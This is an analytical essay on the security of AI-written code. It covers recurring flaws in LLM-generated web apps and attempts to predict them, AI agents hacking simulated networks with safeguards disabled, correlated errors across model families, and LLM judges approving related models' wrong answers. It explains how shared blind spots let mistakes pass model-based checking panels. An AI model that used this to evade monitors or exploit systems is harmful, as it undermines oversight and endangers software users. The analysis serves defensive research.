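Newer agents usually write code that works, but much of it is still insecure. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) took 150 vulnerabilities from real software, removed the code around them, and asked six agents to rewrite it from descriptions that never mentioned security. Each vulnerability appeared in three tasks, ranging from filling in a function to rebuilding a large part of the program. Between 73.6% and 91.3% of the solutions worked, depending on the agent. The best agent, running Claude Fable 5, wrote code that both worked and was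 secure in 25.1% of tasks. For every agent, roughly two-thirds or more of the working solutions were insecure.

These tasks were unusually hard because human programmers had already made a security mistake at each of these points, and the researchers favored vulnerabilities with complicated fixes. But the requests were realistic in leaving out security, since *WildCode Revisited* found that people rarely ask ChatGPT about the security of the code it writes.

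The results also suggest that an agent's success depended heavily on which vulnerability it faced. If an agent succeeded 25% of the time and its three attempts at a vulnerability were independent, it would get all three right less than 2% of the time. The best agent did so for 12% of the vulnerabilities. The agents almost never wrote secure code when security depended on a policy that the description had left out.

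Whole web applications also show a mix of working features and likely flaws. In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) had Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each build 100 applications twice, with and without an added paragraph of security requirements. Automatic scanners reported 6,721 findings, about 17 per application. More than 60% were minor or purely informational, and Andročec did not confirm that an attacker could exploit any of them. The added paragraph cut findings by about a third with both agents, but it also roughly doubled the number of outside packages the applications listed, and some of those packages had known flaws.

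An attacker cannot learn from any of these rates which flaws a particular website has. Knowing that half of the sites are vulnerable helps little if the attacker still has to search each one from scratch.

### Guessing hidden flaws from visible features

A visitor to a website can see its login page, search box or payment form, but not the server code behind them. In *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software*, Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) asked whether those visible features and the identity of the model that wrote the site are enough to predict its hidden flaws. The prediction relies on a model's tendency to repeat the same security flaws across prompts, programs and application types, which they call vulnerability persistence. The paper appeared in February 2026, and the group presented a revised version at a workshop of ICML, a machine learning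 conference.

In one study, six models wrote 1,050 programs. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Composer (from the maker of the coding tool Cursor) and xAI's Grok. Of these programs, 900 were fairly large web applications and 150 were smaller ones. Both sets consisted of online shops, internal business tools, social media, blogs and dashboards.

The researchers used two static analysis scanners, CodeQL and Semgrep, to decide which flaws each program contained. These scanners inspect source code for likely flaws without running it, and the researchers reported results for each. For every model, they prepared what they call a Feature-Security Table, which lists the flaws that tend to accompany each visible feature. They tested the tables on applications they had not used to prepare them.

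They also measured persistence directly, in four ways. In each measure, a "flaw" is one kind of mistake in the code for one visible feature, counted at most once per program.

- **By feature:** of the flaws found with a given feature, the share that appear in more than one program with that feature.
- **Across rephrasings:** of the flaws found in five differently worded versions of one request, the share that appear in more than one version.
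- **Within a type:** of the flaws found in one type of application, the share that appear in more than one application of that type.
- **Across types:** of the flaws found in one type of application, the share that also appear in at least one application of another type.

The persistence columns below use CodeQL. The last two columns give the success rate on application types that the researchers left out when preparing the table.

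| Model | By feature | Across rephrasings | Within a type | Across types | Success, CodeQL | Success, Semgrep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 23% | 34% | 42% | 81% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | 21% | 32% | 54% | 79% | 86% |
| Composer | 44% | 36% | 46% | 57% | 75% | 81% |
| Grok | 31% | 12% | 28% | 57% | 75% | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 51% | 25% | 41% | 59% | 71% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 30% | 36% | 53% | 57% | 70% |

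Rewording a request considerably changed which flaws appeared. Most flaws appeared in only one of the five versions, and the share that appeared in at least two ranged from 12% for Grok to 36% for Composer. If every flaw had the same chance of appearing in any version, these shares would imply a chance of about 6% for Grok and 18% for Composer.

The success rates are much higher. GPT-5.2's table succeeded on about 81% of applications of unseen types according to CodeQL, and 85% according to Semgrep. Both sets of numbers can be right because success was defined generously.

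### What the success rates measure

A prediction succeeded if the scanner reported at least one of the predicted kinds of flaw. On average, the researchers made about five predictions per application for CodeQL and eight for Semgrep. The success rate was highest for Gemini 3 Pro's applications, at 54%, followed by GPT-5.2's, at 36%.

A correct prediction gives only the kind of flaw, not its location in the program or whether an attacker can reach it. Kordonsky and colleagues state that they predict scanner findings, not successful break-ins. An attacker would still have to find the flaw and a way to reach it, whereas anyone who knew one of the repeated signing keys in Invicti's study could try it immediately.

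The researchers also report coverage, the share of an application's flaws that they predicted. For GPT-5.2 on unseen types, it was 79% with CodeQL. This figure adds less information than it seems to, because for three of the six models, coverage and success on unseen types were identical with CodeQL. That can happen only if the researchers predicted either all or none of the flaws in each application. Most of those applications probably had only one kind of flaw that CodeQL could detect, which would make the two measures equal.

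#### Small numbers behind the perfect scores

The abstract mentions perfect success in several categories. Those scores come from tests that used new requests but the same application types the researchers had used to prepare the tables. Each model wrote only five test applications of each type, and some results rest on even fewer. For example, five applications cannot produce a success rate of 33.33%.

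The published confidence intervals match 68 successes in 98 applications for CodeQL and 87 in 120 for Semgrep, although the six models wrote 150 test applications. The missing applications are probably those in which the scanner found nothing. An attacker would not know beforehand which ones to leave out and would have to try all 150. If so, the attacker would have made a correct prediction for 45% of them by CodeQL's count and 58% by Semgrep's, compared with the reported 69.4% and 72.5%.

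With CodeQL, 13 of the 30 combinations of model and application type had a perfect score. Judging from their percentages, the other 17 account for at least 66 of the 98 applications, so the perfect scores are based on an average of only about two applications each.

The tests on unseen types used more programs, so their results are more reliable than the perfect scores. GPT-5.2's success rate of 76.47% for online shops, for example, requires at least 17 programs. But the study had only ten distinct requests for each type of large application, so some of those programs must come from different wordings of the same request and are not fully independent.

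#### Scanners as judges

The researchers checked a random sample of scanner findings by hand and judged that 82% of CodeQL's and 74% of Semgrep's pointed to insecure code. Those rates are respectable for automatic tools, but the same scanners supplied both the flaws in the tables and the answers used to grade the predictions. If a scanner raises the same false alarm whenever a model writes a certain harmless pattern, that alarm appears in the results as a recurring flaw and then as a successful prediction. Scanners also miss flaws, so some predictions graded as wrong may have been right.

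The visible features are another source of uncertainty. For consistency, the researchers took them from the test applications' source code instead of browsing the finished sites, and a manual check found that the labels matched what a visitor could see. But the labeling method they describe starts from code that a scanner has flagged. If they collected the test applications' features this way, they may have looked up mainly features already known to have a flaw. A real attacker would see every feature, flawed or not, and would make more wrong guesses.

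They demonstrated the approach on a matchmaking site that Grok had written. They found evidence for two predicted weaknesses, but measured one in a separate local test rather than by attacking the running site. They could not confirm a third because the site's database was not running. By their count, they had identified two of the site's four types of vulnerability using the table. Some of the predictions therefore correspond to real problems, but the demonstration covered only one application.

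### Persistence and success do not rise together

Kordonsky and colleagues' own figures don't support their view that high persistence is a sign that a model's flaws are easier to predict. Gemini 3 Flash ranked second in persistence across rephrasings but last in prediction success. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest persistence by feature but ranked fifth in prediction success with CodeQL. GPT-5.2 shared the fewest flaws across application types but had the highest prediction success on unseen types with CodeQL. On all four measures, models that repeated their flaws more were, if anything, slightly harder to predict with CodeQL, although six models are too few to establish a trend.

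This is probably because the persistence measures count every distinct flaw equally, however often it occurs. If a model writes one flaw into every application and 20 others once each, only one of its 21 flaws recurs. Its persistence is therefore below 5%, but an attacker who always guesses the common flaw will always succeed. A model can also have high persistence because it has many flaws that each appear in two or three programs out of 100, which leaves an attacker with no good first guess.

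A few very common flaws matter more to an attacker than a high average rate of repetition. Similarly, a few names accounted for much of the total among the invented package names that Churilov studied.

The ranking of models is also unstable. On unseen types among the smaller applications, Gemini 3 Flash rose from last place to first with CodeQL, averaging 80%, while Claude Opus 4.5 fell from second place to last, at 50%. Kordonsky and colleagues attribute the weaker results on this set to its applications having fewer visible features, an average of 2.5 compared with 8.6. That may explain Claude's fall, but not Gemini 3 Flash's rise. Each comparison includes so few programs that some of these changes are probably due to chance.

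#### Do the flaws belong to the model or to the type of application?

Kordonsky and colleagues report that flaws carry over between application types more reliably than they recur within one. Averaged over the models, 54% of the flaws in one type also appeared in another, while 36% appeared more than once within a type. The researchers call this a "universality gap" and conclude that many flaws come from how a model generally writes code.

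The comparison is uneven because the two measures cover different numbers of programs. A flaw counts as recurring within a type if it appears twice among the programs of that type, but it counts as carrying over if it appears just once among the programs of the other four types, a pool about four times as large.

Suppose a model writes 25 applications of each type, and each application has a 2% chance of containing a certain flaw, regardless of type. If the flaw appears in at least one online shop, the chance that it appears in more than one is about 22%. The chance that it appears in at least one of the 100 applications of other types is about 87%. The gap is large even though the type of application makes no difference.

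A gap of the published size therefore can't show that flaws carry over to other types of application more easily than they recur within one type. The high success rates on unseen types are better evidence that some flaws are common to many types. A fairer comparison would use equal numbers of programs from inside and outside each type.

### How much depends on knowing the model?

A high success rate could simply mean that a few flaws are common in all web applications. An attacker would then not need to know which model wrote a site, or even that one did. The revised paper includes several checks for this possibility.

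In one check, Kordonsky and colleagues replaced the table's predictions with the same number of random guesses. They drew the guesses from the kinds of flaw they had seen often enough to include, 28 for CodeQL and 39 for Semgrep. Success fell from 69.4% to about 10% with CodeQL and from 72.5% to about 20% with Semgrep. The tables clearly contain useful information, but random guessing is a weak baseline because it picks rare flaws as often as common ones.

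When Semgrep's three most common flaws were removed from both the predictions and the answers, the tables still succeeded on 63.6% of the applications that had other flaws, compared with 18.3% for random guesses. So the tables also help predict less common flaws.

When Kordonsky and colleagues looked up each application in a table prepared for one of the other five models, coverage with Semgrep fell by an average of 16.4 percentage points, leaving nearly three-quarters of the original coverage. The success rate fell by 25.7 points for Grok, 14.3 for Composer and 13.8 for Claude Opus 4.5. They emphasize these losses, which are well above the variation between repeated runs and show that the models have distinct profiles. The remaining coverage is just as important because it suggests that most of what a table contributes applies to generated web applications in general. An attacker who misidentifies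 the model would therefore still make many correct predictions.

This relaxes one of the attack's main requirements. Kordonsky and colleagues assume that an attacker knows or can infer which model wrote a site, and cite other work on identifying models from their output. The same finding also weakens the case for attributing all these flaws to one model. Some may come from widely used frameworks or examples that every model has learned from, and human programmers may make the same mistakes. The study didn't include applications written by people, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

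The researchers did not compare their method with a fixed list of the most common flaws, used for every application regardless of its features. Such a list might do fairly well. In their published table for Claude Opus 4.5, one kind of flaw appears beside 15 of the 22 features. An attacker using the table would look for that flaw after seeing any of those 15 features, so knowing an application's features adds little in that case.

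As Kordonsky and colleagues acknowledge, security testers already use a site's visible features to judge where it is likely to be weak. A comparison with an experienced tester's first few guesses would show how much an attacker gains from studying a particular model, which a comparison with random guesses cannot show.

The results also depend on how people ask for their software. The sample request that Kordonsky and colleagues print describes a data platform's functions and color scheme but doesn't mention security. Adding security requirements changes the code, and Andročec's experiment, which used the newer Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, suggests that it removes some flaws but leaves many. Andročec counted findings but did not measure how predictable they were, so it is unknown whether the remaining flaws are the same from one application to the next.

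### Would an attacker need a list?

A list of likely flaws saves an attacker the work of searching, but AI agents are making that work much cheaper. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a test on a simulated company network. The institute had put the network's design through a security review and had planted no way to break in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing.

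Progress has been fast. Earlier in 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an older simulated attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The AI Security Institute estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours.

If breaking into a network costs this little, an attacker targeting one company can have an agent examine its systems directly, without knowing which model wrote the software. The agent may also find flaws that aren't on any list, including human programmers' mistakes and errors in how the company set up its machines. This is a serious objection to the importance of the Feature-Security Table, and it will get stronger as models improve and prices fall.

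However, the test conditions favored the attacker. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, and a setup error gave the model a head start. No security team was watching the network, so the test does not show how often a defender would have noticed the attack and stopped it. An agent that explores a network for hours makes many requests, any of which may trigger an alarm, while an attacker who starts with a list of five likely flaws can make fewer requests and may finish before anyone notices.

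Agents also sometimes fail, particularly on real products. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports on challenges that required finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium, 39% of the hard and none of the most difficult. A good hint about where to look might turn some failures into successes, though Irregular didn't test this.

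Knowing a common flaw in advance saves an attacker the most when there are many targets and the attacker doesn't care which ones are compromised. At $50 each, examining 10,000 small websites would cost $500,000, probably more than most of those sites are worth to a thief. Checking them all for one common flaw can cost very little, and the attacker can then spend the $50 only on sites that seem to have it. The Slammer worm succeeded similarly by trying one known flaw on huge numbers of addresses.

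An attacker can also give an agent a list of likely flaws. Kordonsky and colleagues present their predictions as a guide to what a person or an automatic tool should check first. But a capable agent has learned from a large amount of web code, so it may already try the most common flaws first without a list. No published experiment appears to have measured how much time or money a list would save such an agent, or how many alarms it would avoid.

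## Whether different model families make different mistakes

A company could try to guard against one model's recurring errors by adding a model from another family, either from a different developer or built on a different base model. The second model could check the first one's work or do some of it. This helps only if the two models make different mistakes. The earlier cases are mixed. Language models from different developers invent some of the same package names, but the program trained to beat KataGo rarely beat other Go programs.

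Model families can be compared by measuring error correlation, which is how much more often two systems fail on the same cases than their individual error rates would predict by chance. Software engineers measured it in human-written programs long before language models existed.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

In N-version programming, several programmers separately write a program from the same specification. All the versions run on each input, and the system uses the majority output. As with spare machines, calculations that predict a large gain in reliability assume that the versions fail independently.

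*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such failures are independent. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were not allowed to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared its 241 outputs per input with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

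The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If version *i* fails on a share $p_i$ of inputs and the failures are independent, the chance that two or more versions fail on the same input is

$$P = 1 - \prod_i (1-p_i) - \sum_i p_i \prod_{j \neq i} (1-p_j)$$

The first product is the chance that no version fails, and the sum is the chance that exactly one does. The formula predicts that these 27 programs would fail jointly on about 127 of the million inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). They actually failed together on 1,255, about ten times as many. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

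About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, each program had to check whether three points lie on a straight line. One way is to measure the angle they form, which is 0 or 180 degrees if the points are in line. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This fault caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analyzed so far all involved students from both universities, so a common teacher could not explain them. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and that people tend to make the same mistakes on the harder parts.

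### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at UCLA, and three of his former students blamed the way the programs had been written. They called the process casual, the problem small and the testing inadequate. In their own experiment with six programs, 82 faults were removed before the programs were accepted, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

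Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answered that counting identical faults does not test whether programs fail independently, because two different faults can make programs fail on the same input. The UCLA group had not published how often its programs failed together. Its 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms in detail, which left the programmers less room to differ. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later ran 20 programs from another project and also rejected the hypothesis that they failed independently.

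I think Knight and Leveson were right about independence, though most of this account comes from their side. The 1986 paper had already acknowledged the critics' fair point that one small problem solved by students can't show how strong the correlation will be elsewhere. It also claimed only that calculations based on independence may overstate how much voting helps, not that voting is useless.

More testing cannot always settle whether models fail independently. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence for systems that must almost never fail. For example, aviation regulators in practice allow critical aircraft systems at most one failure per billion hours, which is an average of one in about 114,000 years of operation.

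### The same experiment with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with AI models in place of students. They ran 23 models through five coding tools and had each model write the missile program in three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 entry tests, and 27 of those never failed on a million further inputs. Programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent.

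That count understates how much the programs had in common. The published totals are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs all failing on the same 419 inputs and another two failing together on the other ten. The groups that failed together included programs written with different coding tools and in different programming languages. The most common fault was in calculating the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger.

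Ron and colleagues still conclude that voting is useful. They tried every combination of three programs, and majority voting cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131. But one very bad program caused more than half of all the individual failures, and without it the single-program average would have been about 173. Voting mostly protected against that outlier. It could not protect against the circle fault when two of the three programs had it, and by the pattern above, nearly a third of the combinations would have failed on all 419 inputs.

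These inputs made up only 0.04% of a random sample, but anyone who understood the circle fault could choose an input that triggers it every time in programs written by different companies' models.

The experiment covered only one problem, with one program for each combination of tool, model and language. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* covered 224 contest problems and 12 models. It discarded programs that failed basic tests, then simulated votes among the rest. Voting among five programs from the same model delivered 24% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 44% when the programs came from different models. Changing the prompt or the programming language made much less difference than changing the model.

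Failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest input a program must accept. The size of this increase is uncertain because there were about twice as many edge-case tests, which raises the measure's maximum score. The overlap is still worrying because attackers often try unusual inputs first.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

Two models can both get a question wrong but give different answers, so a stricter test is whether they give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice results from two leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on a shared set of questions.

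One study compared 71 models on 14,042 questions from HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices would have matched a third of the time. The study also compared 349 models on 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When two of these models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time. Most of these questions had ten options, so random choices would have matched only 12.7% of the time.

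Sharing a developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and by 2.2 on HELM. Sharing a basic architecture, a comparison possible only for the Hugging Face models, raised it by 7.6 points. These effects are small compared with the agreement between models that share neither. On HELM, two models of average accuracy from different developers still gave the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions both got wrong.

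More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for developer and architecture. On HELM, agreement with an average model was about 5.5 points higher for a model one standard deviation more accurate than average. If this trend continues, switching to another leading model will bring less variety in errors as models improve.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* reports contrary evidence for code: programs from stronger models had more distinctive patterns of failure than those from weaker ones. However, Kim and colleagues counted matching wrong answers, while this study counted failures on the same tests. It is therefore unclear whether better models will also converge on the same security flaws.

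Models from different companies can also be closely related. When two of Meta's Llama models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time, as would be expected if one was built from the other. But a Google model and one sold by the company Writer did so 99.87% of the time, so a customer who used both for variety would have gained almost nothing. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between those two models.

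The models on these leaderboards are now old, and multiple-choice questions are a poor guide to open-ended work. Two models that both answer incorrectly can easily pick the same wrong answer by chance when there are only three. The format can also hide joint failures, because a model that doesn't know the answer may still guess it. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compares 67 models on the same difficult science questions in two formats. Every model got some of the same questions wrong when they had to write their own answers, but this almost never happened when they could choose from options.

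### Models that judge their relatives

Companies often have one language model check another's work because human reviewers are slow and expensive. Kim and colleagues tested a simple version of this, in which one model, the judge, graded another model's answers against its own. If both models chose the same wrong answer, the judge marked it correct.

Suppose a judge model and the model it grades are both wrong on the same 200 questions. With HELM's average agreement of 60%, the judge would approve 120 of the other model's errors. If their wrong answers matched only by chance, it would approve about 67. With the two Llama models, it would approve 194. Judges in the experiment overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially related models. They underrated more accurate models because they marked correct answers as wrong whenever their own answers were wrong.

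A judge may also prefer the writing style of models from its own family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work by Spiliopoulou and colleagues that found a preference for the judge's own family after adjusting for answer quality. Without this adjustment, a judge could appear biased when its family's answers were in fact better.

Choosing a judge from another model family may do little to prevent shared mistakes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested how well 15 open models from five families judged whether factual claims were true, using simple classifiers called probes to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of probe, the error correlation averaged 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only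 slightly lower for different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another type of probe, the correlation was also lower for different families, but the share was higher, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

The reason is that two models can accept the same false claim by coincidence, and this happens often if each makes many mistakes. If they accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the false claims, and their errors have correlation *r*, the share that both accept is

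$$p_1p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 4% of the time. A correlation of 0.36 between their errors adds 5.8 percentage points, and a correlation of 0.26 adds 4.2, so the lower correlation reduces the total only from 9.8% to 8.2%. If the model from the other family accepts 26% of false claims instead of 20%, the total at the lower correlation is again 9.8%.

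Which two models were paired mattered far more than whether they were related. Gorbett and colleagues found that the share of false claims both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29% across the pairs they tested. A company choosing a judge would therefore learn more from testing the pair on its own kind of work than from comparing the models' developers.

### How many independent votes?

A larger panel of models might seem safer, but correlated errors reduce its value. If *N* models' errors are equally variable and any two have correlation *r*, the variance of their average error is 1 + (*N*−1)*r* times what it would be for independent models, the same factor as for the flawed deployments in the first section. The variance of an average of independent errors shrinks in proportion to their number, so dividing *N* by this factor gives the effective number of independent models:

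$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}$$

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, applied this formula to models that bet on the answers to questions. In separate runs of four small models from different families, two copies of the same model had an average error correlation of 0.68, so ten copies count as about 1.4 independent voters. The correlation between families was 0.396. Ten voters with that correlation count as about 2.2 independent voters, roughly 55% more.

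The figure of 2.2 applies only if no two of the ten models are related, which would require ten separate families. With fewer families, some pairs would still be copies of each other. The table shows what more realistic mixtures would achieve, calculated from the study's two correlations.

| Ten models drawn from | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| One family, all copies | 0.68 | 1.4 |
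| Two families, five copies of each | 0.52 | 1.8 |
| Four families, two or three copies of each | 0.45 | 2.0 |
| Ten families, one model from each | 0.40 | 2.2 |

Adding more models soon stops helping. As *N* grows, the effective number of votes approaches 1/*r*, so a correlation of 0.396 would limit a thousand unrelated models to about 2.5 votes. When Begin and colleagues increased the number of copies in the simulated markets from five to 40, accuracy stayed about the same, and none of the markets clearly beat a single model working alone.

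Giving the ten copies different roles, such as skeptic or subject expert, reduced their correlation from 0.60 to 0.44, almost as low as with models from different families. Much of the original correlation seems to come from preference optimization, the training stage that teaches a model to favor answers that people or other judges prefer. In one 70-billion-parameter model, this stage raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75. In Parikh's results for one-word answers, an earlier stage, fine-tuning on examples, seemed to matter more, so the main cause may depend on the task.

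Begin and colleagues used small, older models and a set of questions designed around popular misconceptions, which probably raised the correlations. But *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a very similar figure for a panel of nine language models. Their average correlation was 0.391, which made them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), while independent errors would have produced less than one such case.

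Other results vary widely, so no single number describes how much different families have in common. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.90 for a group of eight models across 62 tasks, but a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini.

The effective number can also make a panel look safer than it is. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* reports that all the models failed together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as estimates based on pairs of models predicted. An attacker trying to get a mistake past a whole panel needs these shared failures. No method of choosing among the models' answers, including voting, can correct them.

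### Too much agreement, compared with what?

Correlations between models' forecasting errors can easily mislead. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, which would make the three models equivalent to only about 1.2 independent forecasters.

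But two forecasters can have correlated errors without sharing a false belief. If both gave every event a probability of 50%, they would always miss by 50 percentage points in the same direction, and their errors would correlate perfectly. Surprising events also push all forecasters' errors the same way. Spiro points out that errors among human forecasters usually correlate at only 0.1 to 0.3, which suggests the models do have more in common. That comparison is imperfect because the human figures come from other research.

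*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) raises a similar objection to much of the research on agreement between models, including Kim's study, which Garg co-wrote. To call agreement excessive, a researcher has to decide how much agreement to expect from independent models. Most calculations base this on the models' accuracy alone and ignore that some questions are harder than others.

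Suppose two models take a test with 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones. Each gets 10% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones wrong, and their errors are independent within each group. Each model is therefore wrong on 30 of the 100 questions. If their errors were also independent across the whole test, both would be wrong on an average of nine questions (0.3 × 0.3 × 100). Instead, both are wrong on an average of 13, of which 0.5 are easy and 12.5 are hard. The correlation between their errors is 0.19 over the whole test but zero within each group.

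When Jo and colleagues accounted for question difficulty in the baseline for the two leaderboards, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative. They also treated each answer option as a separate item, so an especially tempting wrong answer counted as a kind of difficulty.

This doesn't prove that the models were independent, because the researchers had to infer which questions were hard from the models' own mistakes. Suppose a third model in the example gets only 10% of each group wrong. The "hard" questions then turn out to be a shared weakness of the first two models. Without the third model, nobody could tell that weakness from real difficulty. The same thing happened with real data. Jo and colleagues found almost no excess correlation when they analyzed only OpenAI's models, but it appeared as they added models from other developers. They also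 proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement. They conclude that they can't tell from the HELM data whether the models are nearly independent or so alike that the method can't detect their similarity.

An attacker has little reason to care which explanation is right, because the two models in the example fail together on 13 questions either way, and someone who can find those questions can exploit both models. A defender does need to know, because adding a model from another family could help if the first two share a weakness, but not if the task is hard for every available model.

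The choice of questions matters to both sides, because a test made up mostly of difficult cases will show more joint failures than ordinary use. The code experiment with 224 problems, for example, excluded by design any problems that most programs solved or most failed, so its results don't show how often different models' programs would fail together in everyday software.

### What diversity costs

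A company that uses several model families has more to maintain. It has to test every new version of each model, adapt its instructions to each and protect its accounts with several providers. Knight and Leveson noted that even in hardware, adding redundant parts can make a system less reliable because more parts can fail.

As with operating systems, variety can also help an attacker who needs only one way in. If two models each write half of the company's programs, a flaw specific to one model affects half as many programs, but an attacker can look for both models' typical flaws.

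A company that adds variety may also have to replace a good model with a worse one. In Ron's experiment, none of the 11 programs that OpenAI's Codex contributed to the million-input test failed. A company that had used only Codex for this task would have done better than one that chose three programs at random from the whole collection, though one problem isn't enough to show that Codex is generally more reliable.

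Choosing the most accurate model can lead to worse results when everybody does it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved this for a simplified job market in which two firms each hire one person. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available.

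Suppose two firms hire in turn from three candidates, only one of whom is good. A human evaluator ranks the good candidate first 50% of the time, second 25% of the time and third 25% of the time. An algorithm ranks the good candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% of the time and third 20% of the time. If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two candidates in its ranking, so one of them gets the good candidate 80% of the time. If they use separate human evaluators, the first firm gets the good candidate 50% of the time. When it doesn't, the second firm does 62.5% of the time, because its evaluator may have ranked the good candidate first, or second behind the person the first firm hired. One of the firms then gets the good candidate 81.25% of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625).

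Both firms would do slightly better on average with separate evaluators, but neither has a reason to switch, because each improves its own chances by using the algorithm whatever the other does. This result depends on the algorithm being only moderately better. If it ranked the good candidate first 70% of the time, second 15% of the time and third 15% of the time, the two firms would succeed 85% of the time by sharing it.

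Kleinberg and Raghavan's model has no attacker, so the loss comes entirely from ordinary mistakes that both firms share. Kim and colleagues simulated a similar market with real language models, in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. Even when 20 firms each picked a model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if every firm had ranked them randomly. Some of those applicants were probably a poor fit for the job, so the models' shared mistakes account for only part of the difference.

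## Randomizing, checking and auditing

Using several model families is expensive and removes only some shared errors. A company that stays with one model can try to vary what the model writes, or check the output before anyone relies on it. It can also find out which mistakes the model repeats and search its own code for them. Operating systems have used variation as a defense for more than 20 years.

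### Identical programs with different memory layouts

One common attack sends a program more data than it has set aside room for. The excess overwrites neighboring memory, and a skilled attacker can use this to make the program jump to an address they choose. If every copy of the program keeps its code and data at the same addresses, an attack that works on one copy works on all.

Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997), in *Building Diverse Computer Systems*, proposed making each copy of a program different in ways its user would not notice. To demonstrate this, they altered a compiler so that it left random amounts of unused space in a program's memory, and a known attack on a Linux printing program stopped working. Address space layout randomization, now standard in the major operating systems, similarly places a program's main parts at random addresses each time it starts. Flaws in the program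 remain, but an attacker who guesses the wrong address usually just crashes it.

The protection depends on how many addresses are possible. In *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, Shacham and colleagues (2004) attacked a web server on a 32-bit Linux system, where the position of shared code had 16 random bits, or 65,536 possible values. The server replaced each crashed process with one that had the same layout, so the attacker could keep guessing. A successful attack took 216 seconds on average.

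Choosing a new layout after every crash would only have doubled the average number of tries, from about 32,768 to 65,536, because the attacker could no longer rule out wrong guesses. Larger addresses help much more. With 40 random bits, which a 64-bit computer has room for, the same attack at the same speed would take about 115 years.

Layout randomization does nothing against an attack that needs no memory address, such as guessing an administrator's password or registering a package name that a model has invented. Randomization could protect against these attacks only if it varied the model's output itself.

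### Does sampling again change the flaws?

A model's output already varies from run to run, but much less evenly than a random memory layout. If a model writes a particular flaw into one program in 20, an attacker has to try 20 sites on average to find it, which is equivalent to about four bits of randomness.

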